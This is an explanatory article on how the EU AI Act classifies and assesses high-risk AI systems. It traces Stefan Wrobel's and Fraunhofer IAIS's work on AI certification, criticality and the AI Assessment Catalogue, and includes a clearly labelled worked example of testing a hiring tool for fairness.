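# Stefan Wrobel on the EU AI Act and the testing of high-risk AI systems

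## Who Wrobel is and how the AI Act tests high-risk systems

Stefan Wrobel is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and data mining. He is a professor at the University of Bonn and director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's organisation for applied research. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network* describes these two roles as a joint post. According to the Lamarr Institute's profile page, *Stefan Wrobel*, he studied in Bonn and Atlanta, earned his doctorate in Dortmund and was a professor in Magdeburg before taking up his present position in 2002. He also co-directs the Lamarr Institute, a research centre for machine learning and AI. The institute's page for a 2026 conference in Bonn, *AI26*, still lists him in all three posts.

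Fraunhofer IAIS develops methods for testing AI and began doing so before there was a European AI law. A press release of July 2019, Fraunhofer IAIS's *White paper*, announced an inspection catalogue for AI applications and a certification process in which accredited examiners would check them. In it, Wrobel described the purpose of certification as quality standards for European AI, a responsible approach to the technology and fair competition. The institute's AI Assessment Catalogue, a guide to testing an AI application for trustworthiness, grew out of this work. Demand for such methods depends on which systems the law requires to be tested, against what and by whom, so the institute has a stake in the law as well as expertise. Wrobel has made few public statements on the law, and the positions of his colleagues or of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft are not necessarily his.

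### Four levels of risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The same image-recognition technique can carry no obligations in a video game but strict ones in a surgical robot. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans practices such as social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, only if they meet set requirements. Limited-risk systems carry duties of openness. For example, a chatbot's provider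 must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no such obligations. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union*, a plain-language guide from a German expert network on AI, places most AI systems at this level and gives AI in video games as its example.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or the product it is. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including the rules for medical devices. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

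The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not count, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would count, while software that shortens the wait for the lift normally would not. The Digital Omnibus on AI also excludes products that need an outside examination solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

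The other way is through the use itself. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Under Article 6(3), a provider (the company or body that puts a system on the market under its own name) can conclude that its system is not high-risk, even if its use is listed, because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that judgement before sale and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

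### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Every high-risk system has to meet seven groups of requirements, apart from those in certain product sectors that have their own regime (see below). In plain words:

- Article 9: a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the provider keeps up for the system's whole life.
- Article 10: training and test data that are representative and as free of errors as possible, with checks for biases that could lead to discrimination.
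- Article 11: technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale, from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12: automatic logs of events, such as malfunctions.
- Article 13: instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear.
- Article 14: effective human oversight, including a way to bring the system to a safe stop.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

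Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for continuing to comply with the Act.

These requirements are broad. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate for a CV sorter, and Article 10 has no formula for deciding when a data set is representative enough. Someone has to turn these requirements into tests with thresholds, which is the kind of work Fraunhofer IAIS does.

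The 2026 amendments kept the seven articles but changed details. Small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. The permission to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which extends it to companies and authorities that only use a high-risk system, and to other AI systems. A system that meets the cybersecurity conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people equally well, so that those laws can apply instead of individual requirements of the AI Act.

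### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell software that sorts job applications. Employment is on the Annex III list, so the company first builds the system to the requirements above and sets up its quality management. It then writes the technical documentation, which provides the evidence for the later steps. The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the system is checked against the requirements.

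If the result is positive, the company draws up a declaration of conformity, a written statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, and applies the CE marking, which shows that a product meets the applicable EU rules. It also enters the system in an EU database. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also register. The guide from Plattform Lernende Systeme places the company's registration before the declaration and the marking, but all three steps come before the sale.

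A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user simply keeps using it. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

### Who carries out the assessment

The steps are much the same for every stand-alone system, but the examiner varies. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules.

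For seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics, the provider has to use internal control, which means it assesses its own system without an outside examiner. Under Annex VI, the maker of the CV sorter, for example, has to verify that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. National authorities can still investigate once the product is on the market.

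Biometric systems have a stricter rule. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full, or has applied common specifications, may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state. The Commission can issue common specifications where standards are lacking. A provider that has applied neither, or only part of a standard, must use a notified body, as must every provider while neither standards nor common specifications exist. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment covers the restricted part. The guide from Plattform Lernende Systeme states that notified bodies are mandatory for all biometric applications, which is stricter than the law. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

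An outside assessment goes much deeper than internal control. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body audits the quality management system, examines the technical documentation and can get full access to the training and test data when its task requires it. It can demand further tests from the provider and must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. It then either issues a certificate, followed by periodic audits, or refuses one and gives reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

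The Digital Omnibus on AI added a list of codes that define what each notified body is competent to examine. Some codes refer to product laws or types of biometric system. Others refer to technologies, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. Experience with image recognition does not by itself qualify a body to assess a language model.

Regulated products follow their sector's existing procedure, and Articles 9 to 15 become part of it. A manufacturer of a medical device with an AI component therefore goes through the medical device procedure, which must also cover the AI requirements and the quality management system. Notified bodies from the product sectors may assess the AI part if their designation already included a check of certain competences, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product also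 falls under Annex III, the sector's procedure takes precedence.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside examination if it has followed harmonised standards. The 2026 text confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when a product has an AI component, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Machinery no longer falls under this system, because the amendments moved it to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

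Plattform Lernende Systeme attributes the reliance on internal control partly to a shortage of expertise and standards among the organisations that could do outside assessments. Under the Act, the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What a harmonised standard changes

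A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act. Their use is voluntary, but if a provider builds its system to one, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Without a standard, the provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means for its product and defend that reading if an authority questions it.

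Whether following a standard affects who examines a system depends on the assessment route. The provider of a CV sorter assesses its own system with or without a standard, but a standard makes the assessment easier to carry out and defend. For biometric systems, and for products whose sector allows it, following the standards can remove the need for an outside examiner. The content of the standards therefore matters a great deal, and they are late. The European Union gives the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk obligations. It has also instructed the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, so that manufacturers do not have to prove similar things twice.

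### Certification is something else

Conformity assessment under the AI Act is a legal duty, and in most Annex III areas the provider performs it alone. In everyday speech, people call a product that has passed this assessment "certified", which is misleading for most high-risk systems. Certification means that an impartial third party confirms that a product or process meets a standard, and a company may seek it voluntarily. Fraunhofer IAIS had this in mind in 2019 when it planned for accredited examiners.

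Independent certification and the Act's conformity assessment overlap when a notified body is involved, because that body is independent and issues a certificate. Otherwise, the two are separate. The maker of CV-sorting software could hire an outside examiner and use the findings in its technical documentation, but it would still have to complete the internal control procedure and sign the declaration of conformity itself. An employer who sees the CE marking on such software can conclude only that its maker has judged it compliant.

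## The papers of 2019 to 2021: which AI systems should be tested, and by whom

Wrobel is a named co-author of three papers on testing AI from 2019 to 2021. Two came out before the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the third was a response to it. Only a press quotation, a foreword signed with two colleagues and a short interview given with another come close to Wrobel's own words.

### 2019: a certificate from neutral examiners

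The first paper, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, came from a project in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which Fraunhofer IAIS worked with philosophers and lawyers from Bonn and Cologne. Cremers, Englander, Wrobel and ten others wrote it. They argue that AI applications use so much data and such complex models that users can hardly check whether a product does what its maker promises. They propose that accredited examiners do the checking, in six areas: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security and reliability. The examiners would judge whether an application is lawful and ethically acceptable as well as whether it works.

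In the press release from Fraunhofer IAIS, Wrobel said that certification should "help establish quality standards for AI made in Europe" and support responsible use and fair competition. The paper's foreword, which Wrobel signed with the philosopher Markus Gabriel and the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski, gives the same three aims in almost the same words. A common standard helps competition by letting buyers compare products from different makers.

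Testing AI needs new methods because examiners cannot verify a trained model piece by piece, as they can with ordinary software. They have to measure its performance on separate test data that are statistically similar to the training data. Even then, the model can still fail unexpectedly. Cremers and colleagues mention a traffic-sign recognition system that failed when someone put inconspicuous stickers on the signs. They also warn against rules that stifle innovation or soon become obsolete as technology advances.

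The institute planned to publish a first version of its inspection catalogue by early 2020 and then to start certifying. The AI Assessment Catalogue appeared in 2021.

### 2020: more testing where more is at stake

A short discussion paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme in April 2020 called for a central certification body but left open which AI systems need certification, a question that matters if certification is expensive. Wrobel's working group played a major role in writing the paper, according to *Impulse paper on the certification of AI systems* (2020), a news item from ML2R, a research centre that had Wrobel as one of its spokespeople.

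*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI systems"), published in November 2020, gave a fuller answer. Wrobel led the group of twenty authors with Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen, and Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer in Karlsruhe. The others included employees of Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, whose products certification rules could affect, and a representative of the German trade union federation.

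Their answer depends on criticality, meaning how much harm a system could do in a given use. Most AI systems, in their view, need no certificate. As criticality rises, the state should step in further and the examiner should become more independent of the maker. The main steps, from low to high criticality, are these:

| Who checks | Form of the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or whomever the maker chooses | None, or a voluntary pledge, seal or certificate | Spam filters, plagiarism detection |
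| The maker, sometimes with its business customer | Declaration or mutual check required by law | None given |
| An accredited independent body | Certification required by law | Software that allocates university places |
| A public authority | Certification required by law | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| A body appointed by the state | Official approval before use | Self-driving cars on public roads |
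| The state itself | Restriction or ban | Possibly remote biometric identification |

The Act later relied much less on outside examiners. It puts both education and credit scoring under internal control, whereas on the 2020 scale an independent body would test the university software and a public authority would test the dominant company's credit scoring. However, Heesen and colleagues set no thresholds between the steps of the scale, which is a large gap. They leave the thresholds for regulators to set after a public debate.

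Where certification is necessary, they would test the product, either alone or together with the company's process for developing it. They advise against certifying manufacturers themselves and doubt that certifying individual developers would be worth the money. Every certificate would cover minimum criteria, such as safety, non-discrimination and privacy, and manufacturers could add voluntary ones, such as sustainability and ease of use. The depth of testing would also depend on how critical the system is. Documentation might be enough for a system that can do little harm, while a more critical one would need independent tests.

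Existing organisations would do most of this work. The authors suggest the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations, for functional safety, and the Federal Office for Information Security for IT security. In 2020, though, these organisations lacked standards to test against, and often the tools and expertise. The authors therefore want research institutes, including Wrobel's own, to develop testing tools, help train examiners and take part in technically demanding cases.

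### Systems that keep learning

A certificate describes a system on the day of the test, but some systems keep learning afterwards. In 2019, Cremers and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist phrases from its users within a day. The best safeguard they could offer was constant human monitoring.

In 2020, Heesen and colleagues proposed regular retests, like the periodic inspection of a car. An examiner could keep a frozen copy of the certified version and compare it with the current one. The intervals could lengthen if the system showed no irregularities, or if its manufacturer could prove that further learning would not make it less safe. After a recall, a new certificate would be compulsory. If a manufacturer replaced only one part, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant, examiners might test that part alone, but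 they would have to watch for unexpected effects on the rest.

The Act, by contrast, requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. This takes less work than regular retests, but it depends on how well the provider can foresee what its system will learn. Müller-Quade said in an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, that a one-time, static certificate is not enough for such systems.

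The 2020 paper explains how certification could slow innovation, though it gives no figures for the cost. A start-up may be unable to afford to enter the market. Makers of ordinary software sometimes skip improvements because recertifying the product would cost too much, and the paper says this is likely to be worse for AI, which changes faster. To keep the cost down, it proposes partial retests, lighter checks for less critical systems and no compulsory checks for most others, all of which mean that examiners see less.

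### 2021: the response to the Commission's draft

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems into the four levels of risk that the Act still uses. In November 2021, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel examined this classification in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* ("Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts"). Wrobel is named on the title page and was again one of the three project leads. Fifteen authors jointly wrote the first three chapters and the conclusion. In the fourth chapter, experts answer questions in their own names.

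The joint text supports risk-based regulation but objects to a list of areas in which systems always count as high-risk. The same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so the authors want each case assessed in its context. They propose two tests.

In the first test, an assessor would identify what the system endangers, whether human life or other legally protected interests such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The assessor would then consider how severe the harm could be, for individuals and for society, and how likely it is. Because nobody has good statistics on AI failures, the paper proposes estimating likelihood from how many people use the system and how often, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and whether someone can contain it. Containment is harder if the system's errors spread to connected systems.

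The second test is how much choice people keep. This depends on whether they can switch the system off, overrule it or reverse its decisions, whether they know enough to do so, and whether there is another provider. An AI system that orders the wrong goods online does little damage, since the customer can send them back, but nobody can reverse a fatal accident. acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), the press release for the paper, gives the example of share-trading software, which is more critical if it sells by itself than if it only advises the owner to sell.

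Criticality is highest where the possible harm is great and people have little choice. However, these criteria cannot be combined in a formula. The 2020 paper had already noted that a danger to life weighs heavily even if people can intervene. It also gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is harmless while it cleans an empty flat on its own, but less so if it sends data about the home to the manufacturer.

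The Commission's draft already contained several of these factors, including the number of users, their dependence on the result and whether the result is reversible. *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, proposes adding others, such as the ability to opt out and the structure of the market. Its English summary concludes that the Commission's concept "provides a good orientation function" if such criteria are added.

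Even then, they consider a risk assessment before sale necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI, because any classification simplifies and the harm from AI is hard to foresee. Werner Damm, a computer scientist in Oldenburg, explains part of the difficulty in his own interview. Engineers can calculate the risk of an accident if they know how often each component fails, but they have no reliable way to work out how often a learning system will misjudge something.

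### The example of hate speech

In the press release, Heesen illustrates the argument with software that detects hate speech. She says it seems fairly harmless at first, but a totalitarian state could use it to find and eliminate criticism.

Under the Commission's draft, the level of risk would have depended on who used the software and for what:

- **Minimal risk:** An online forum uses it to flag insults for a moderator. Content moderation was not on the draft's list, so there would be no special obligations.
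- **Limited risk:** The forum adds a chatbot that explains to users why their posts have disappeared. The chatbot would have to make clear that it is a machine.
- **High risk:** The police use the software to build profiles of suspects from their messages. Law enforcement was on the list, and profiling in criminal investigations was one of the uses it covered.
- **Unacceptable risk:** A government uses the results to score how trustworthy its citizens are and punishes those with low scores. The draft banned social scoring by public authorities.

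The draft also took context into account, because its list mostly named uses rather than technologies. But it could only cover uses its drafters had thought of. Heesen's totalitarian state might look for critics without scoring anyone, and then the ban on social scoring would not apply. An EU law on AI products would in any case do little to restrain a dictatorship outside the EU.

A more ordinary case shows the difference better. Suppose a dominant social network deletes posts automatically. Under the draft, this would still have been minimal risk. Under the two tests, criticality would be higher, since the network has many users, they have few alternatives and its errors could distort public debate. (The EU now regulates such platforms through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

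### Case by case or by list

Judging each case individually matches the rules to the harm better, because it can catch a dangerous use that is missing from the list and spare a harmless one that is on it. With a list, however, a company knows which rules will apply before it starts developing a product. This matters most to small companies, which the authors themselves want to protect from excessive regulation.

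The two tests offer much less certainty. They name the factors but not their weights, so two careful assessors could reach different results for the same product. Heesen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hardly possible yet to turn the concept into concrete levels. They also want a new assessment whenever someone combines two AI systems, which would add to the work. Where the state plans compulsory rules, they would let the state or someone it appoints decide. Otherwise, companies would assess their own products.

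The adopted Act keeps the list but adds an element of individual judgement through the exception in Article 6(3), which was not in the 2021 draft. The exception can apply if the system only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
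- prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, always remains high-risk. For example, software that converts CVs into a uniform format could qualify for the exception, but software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics could not.

Like the second test, the exception depends on how much of the decision is left to a human. But it is much narrower, because it ignores whether the applicant can opt out or look for a job elsewhere, and it can only remove listed uses from the high-risk category. To add an unlisted use, the Commission has to amend the list. The provider also makes the initial judgement, although it has an interest in the outcome. These rules give companies more certainty than the two tests would, but they give less protection to people harmed by an unlisted system. There is no evidence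 that the 2021 paper influenced the exception.

### Complaints, liability and false security

Since no assessment before sale can foresee everything, Heesen and colleagues also want protection afterwards. People whom an AI system has harmed, for example through discrimination, should have a quick and easy way to complain. The authors also propose rules on who is responsible for damage, based on who can best assess, bear and remove the risk:

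- **Between companies:** The parties can agree by contract that the company using the system is responsible. There would be exceptions for critical areas, such as personnel decisions, medicine and energy supply.
- **Between companies and consumers:** Sellers could not simply pass responsibility on to their customers. A smart fridge, for example, would need its owner's explicit permission to order food, ideally with a limit on quantity or price. For highly critical systems, responsibility should stay with the manufacturer, except in cases such as gross negligence by the user.
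- **Public authorities:** They would bear full responsibility for discriminatory or harmful results and would have to be able to explain their decisions at any time.

The Act covers only part of this. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a violation complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act does not settle who pays for damage. The EU partly addressed this separately in 2024, when it extended its product liability rules to software.

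Peter Dabrock, an ethicist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and a co-author, goes further than the joint text. In his interview, he argues that if both learning and context determine criticality, regulators face a dilemma. They can try to keep up with every change, which requires very dense rules and hampers innovation. Or they can rely on liability and consumer protection after the fact, in which case he doubts that criticality contributes much to trustworthiness. At best, he thinks, it allows a static, technical assessment in advance. Anyone who used it for the whole legal and ethical evaluation, and perhaps issued certificates on that basis, would be pretending to offer security that in fact requires further, non-technical measures. He argues that the people whose data the systems process would suffer most.

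Wrobel is more optimistic about certificates. In the same chapter, he and Maximilian Poretschkin, who led the institute's certification project, say that highly critical systems need sufficient protection against their risks, and that an independent test and a certificate are one way to provide it. For less critical systems, they say, a certificate can confirm the maker's promises and give the maker a competitive advantage. They also want regulators to take existing rules for sectors such as medicine into account, avoid overregulating uncritical systems, and make sure that the tests are commercially viable. They do not address Dabrock's objection, or say whether the law should require an independent test for every high-risk system or who should pay for it.

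## The December 2022 keynote: how to assess a high-risk system

On 13 December 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, Wrobel gave a keynote on how to test whether an AI system deserves trust. The slides, Wrobel's *Assessing AI Trustworthiness* (2022), have only his name on them, unlike the papers of 2019 to 2021. They don't include everything he said, and no recording or report of the talk appears to be public. Two slides have footers from August and September 2022, so he probably took some of the material from the institute's existing presentations. *Keynotes* (2023), a web page from the international AI society AAAI, also lists him as a keynote speaker for a 2023 symposium on the same subject.

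Wrobel used the subtitle "Necessity, Potential, or Illusion" to raise the possibility that such tests can deliver less than promised. In the slides, he argues that the tests are necessary and have potential, but he presents no argument about illusion. He may have covered it in speech.

### Three reasons for companies

Wrobel gave companies three reasons to want trustworthy AI: to generate business value reliably, to meet society's expectations and so protect the brand, and to comply with the law. The first two would apply even without the AI Act.

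His main example for the first reason was a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in images of the eye. The system was more than 90% accurate, about as good as human experts. Google and Thailand's Ministry of Public Health then introduced it for screening, and researchers followed its use in 11 clinics over eight months. It rejected more than 20% of cases there because the scans were too poor. Staff had to retake images or look after the affected patients, and processing images in the cloud caused long delays.

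The first percentage is how often the system was right about the images it assessed, and the second is how often it gave no assessment. Rejecting a blurred scan may well be the safe choice, but a laboratory test with good images could not have shown how many scans from an ordinary clinic would be unusable. An assessment of the system therefore has to cover where it is used as well as the model.

Wrobel also showed a 2022 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,005 managers from 14 countries on obstacles to using AI. The top three were lack of trust, lack of expertise and lack of suitable products, each named by at least 67% of the managers. This is weaker evidence for testing, because the survey was about AI and climate, and testing would not fix the lack of expertise or suitable products.

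### The draft Act on two slides

Wrobel presented the draft under the heading "Building trust through a legal framework on AI". He sorted AI systems into the four levels of risk, giving candidate selection as the example of a high-risk use and spam filters as an example of minimal risk. For high-risk systems, he listed the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and three steps: conformity assessment, registration in a database and a declaration of conformity. The heading is favourable, and the slides contain no criticism of the draft or proposals to change it.

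The slides also leave out who carries out the conformity assessment. The draft Act left the assessment of candidate-selection systems to the provider, as the final Act does. Someone who saw only the slides could easily assume that an outside examiner was required.

According to Wrobel's slide, Parliament and Council were still working on the draft internally. But the Council had already adopted its position on 6 December, a week before the talk, as the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung note in *The European Union's AI Act*. The Council wanted to let providers judge for themselves whether a listed system was really high-risk, and the exception in Article 6(3) retains that idea.

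### How the AI Assessment Catalogue works

In the second half of the talk, Wrobel discussed methods, mainly the institute's AI Assessment Catalogue. It covers the six areas of the 2019 paper, such as fairness and reliability, and calls them dimensions of trustworthiness. An assessment has four steps.

1. **Risk analysis.** The assessor rates how much protection each dimension needs in the intended use. If the need is low, the dimension drops out. Otherwise, the assessor works out what could go wrong within it.
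2. **Targets.** For each risk, the developer sets criteria that the system has to meet, measurable ones if possible.
3. **Measures.** The developer documents what it has done to meet them. The measures can concern the data, the AI model, the software around the model or the system's operation, and they range from design decisions to tests.
4. **Assurance argument.** The developer explains why the measures meet the criteria, and why meeting the criteria brings the risks under control. The argument proceeds from single risks to whole dimensions and then to the system, including any conflicts between dimensions.

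The first step keeps the work manageable, since the catalogue contains more than 200 criteria. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance. Fairness matters little there because the software is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, but it is crucial for software that assesses creditworthiness. Wrobel's own example was a media company's prototype for writing football reports from live match data. The institute concentrated on reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control. The slides do not include the results.

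The catalogue sets no fixed thresholds. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study from the institute by Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, states that a limit that suits one application would be too weak or too strict for another. The developer therefore has to define its own goals, choose how to measure them and justify both. This makes the method usable for almost any system, but it also lets a developer choose an easy target. An outside assessor can object, but can't cite a threshold from the catalogue in support.

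### An invented example: software that selects candidates

The slides name candidate selection as a high-risk use but do not work through an assessment of it. The example below assesses one risk, using invented figures.

A company sells software that reads job applications and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. In the risk analysis, the company rates the need for protection under fairness as high, because a biased shortlist could keep people from getting a job. One risk is that the software has learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men.

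The company's target is for the share of women who make the shortlist to be at least 0.80 times the share of men who do. It borrows this figure from a rule of thumb in US employment practice. The Act sets no such threshold and requires only "appropriate" ones, as Smuha and Yeung note.

The company tests the software on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The software shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women, so the ratio is 14% ÷ 20% = 0.70, and it fails the test. The developers find that it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women because of parental leave. They remove this factor, retrain the software and test it on a new set of applications of the same size.

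| Version | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | Target of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | Missed |
| After correction | 18% | 16% | 0.89 | Met |

The company can now show in its assurance argument that it identified a risk, set a target before testing, found a cause and met the target on new data. This is useful evidence that an authority could check.

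The improved result does not prove that the ratio will stay above 0.80 in use. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 0.73 to 1.08, so the improvement may be partly due to luck. With 10,000 in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.84 to 0.95. A more careful company would require the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.80.

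The ratio also does not show whether the software picks the right people. If the women in the test were better qualified than the men, a fair shortlist would include a larger share of them, and the software would still be discriminating against them at a ratio of 0.89. The company has not tested for bias against older applicants or ethnic minorities, or looked at the other five dimensions.

Smuha and Yeung have a more basic objection to such figures. They doubt that technical standards can ever measure fundamental rights faithfully, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the right and the circumstances. Such a figure can reveal a problem across many applicants, but it cannot show whether each decision was lawful. In the example, the software could treat an individual woman unfairly even if the ratio were exactly 1.

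### Testing after the system is in use

The test also covers only one version of the software at one point in time. Like the 2020 paper on certification, Mock and colleagues recommend regular follow-up audits, perhaps at longer intervals if the company's procedures for managing AI are certified.

The institute's later white paper *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), which Wrobel did not co-author, explains how developers can keep testing between audits. It recommends that they keep measuring some of what they measured before release, where this is practical to do routinely, and that they watch for drift. Drift can be a change in the inputs (data drift) or in the relationship between the inputs and the correct output (concept drift). If a measurement crosses a set threshold, it can trigger an alarm or retraining.

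Suppose an employer has used the invented software to hire engineers and now wants to hire nurses. Applicants' years of experience and types of degree will probably change. The white paper suggests the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numerical data, such as years of experience, and the chi-square test for categories, such as types of degree. Both compare new data with old, so the employer can use them to detect a change in the applicants long before it knows how well the new hires perform. However, these tests cannot show whether the shortlists have become worse, so the employer would have to repeat the fairness test to find out.

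Fink and colleagues also recommend decision records, short forms in which a team notes what it decided about a risk, why, and who took part. BITMARCK, an IT company that serves German public health insurers, introduced them for each phase of its AI projects. A data scientist there describes the first round as a huge amount of work and the next as easier. According to the BITMARCK chapter, teams may complete the forms late to justify decisions they have already made, because real changes would delay the project. This matters for the Act because, under internal control, the provider's own documents are the main evidence of compliance. A BITMARCK employee wrote the case study, which covers only that company and does not measure whether the AI systems improved.

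### Standards for products and organisations

If every developer chooses its own targets, buyers cannot easily compare the results. Standards could help, and Wrobel presented three projects in this area.

The first was the German standardisation roadmap for AI, which the standards organisations DIN and DKE published in 2020 and revised in 2022 as part of the government's AI strategy. It is a plan for future standards, so a company cannot claim conformity with the Act by following it. Its section on certification calls for a common testing framework, to make assessments comparable, and for criteria that examiners can use to check trustworthiness. Wrobel and his institute took part in the process he was describing. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's 2021 press release *AI Management Systems promote Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the institute led the working group on certification for the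 first edition, and Wrobel was a member of a high-level group that the German government had founded to coordinate AI standardisation and conformity.

In the second project, DIN and its partners were reviewing more than 30,000 existing norms to find out which suit AI and which need revision. For example, a norm may be written for products that behave the same way for their whole life, which is not true of a system that keeps learning. The institute was to define what makes a norm relevant to AI or suitable for it, sort norms into categories, and build a prototype AI tool to help with the review. The project ran from January 2022 to December 2023, so it was about halfway through when Wrobel spoke.

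The third was the study by Mock and colleagues, which concerns organisations. It compares a draft international standard for AI management systems, which later became ISO/IEC 42001, with the proposed Act and two other sets of requirements. A management system is the set of roles, rules and procedures an organisation uses to pursue a goal, such as information security. Wrobel presented the study but is not one of its six authors. The unsigned foreword names Microsoft as the sponsor.

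Mock and colleagues found that the draft standard covered a large part of what the proposed Act required, including risk management and monitoring after sale. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the standard's definition of risk also includes risks to the organisation itself, such as a loss of business. The standard dealt with harm to outsiders mainly through a separate impact assessment. It did not formally describe the quality management system that the Act requires, but its content met the Act's AI-specific requirements for one. Mock and colleagues concluded that a certified management system helps but cannot show that a particular AI product is trustworthy. For example, the maker of the CV software could have excellent procedures and still sell the version with a ratio of 0.70.

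### Should providers assess themselves?

Under internal control, the provider of that software would judge its own work. Smuha and Yeung consider this a central weakness of the Act. The provider decides which remaining risks are acceptable, although other people bear them. A market surveillance authority evaluates a system only if it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, so a false declaration may go unnoticed.

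As evidence, they cite a comparison of toy safety by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan. The EU let toy makers certify their own products, while the United States required independent tests. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls also depend on how actively the authorities look for dangerous toys, and toys are much easier to test than AI.

Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that companies understand their own systems best. Qualified examiners are also scarce, which Plattform Lernende Systeme gives as one reason for the Act's approach. Outside examiners can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade the law required, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A German notified body had approved the implants. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, the body audited the company's quality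 management and did not have to inspect the implants.

Smuha and Yeung see the PIP scandal as a failure of the EU's whole system of product approval. The scandal also supports the distinction Mock and colleagues draw, because the examiner was independent but looked at the organisation instead of the product. The AI Act's procedure is better in this respect because it lets notified bodies test the AI system itself.

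The AI Assessment Catalogue can be used to test the product, but it does not make the examiner independent. A provider can use it for internal control, choose the target and accept its own argument. In that case, the benefit is a written record that an authority could check later if it has reason to.

Wrobel does not address this objection on the slides, and no public reply from him is known. The 2020 paper he co-led called for independent examiners for many systems that the Act lets providers assess themselves. It is unknown whether he considers internal control sufficient for candidate selection.

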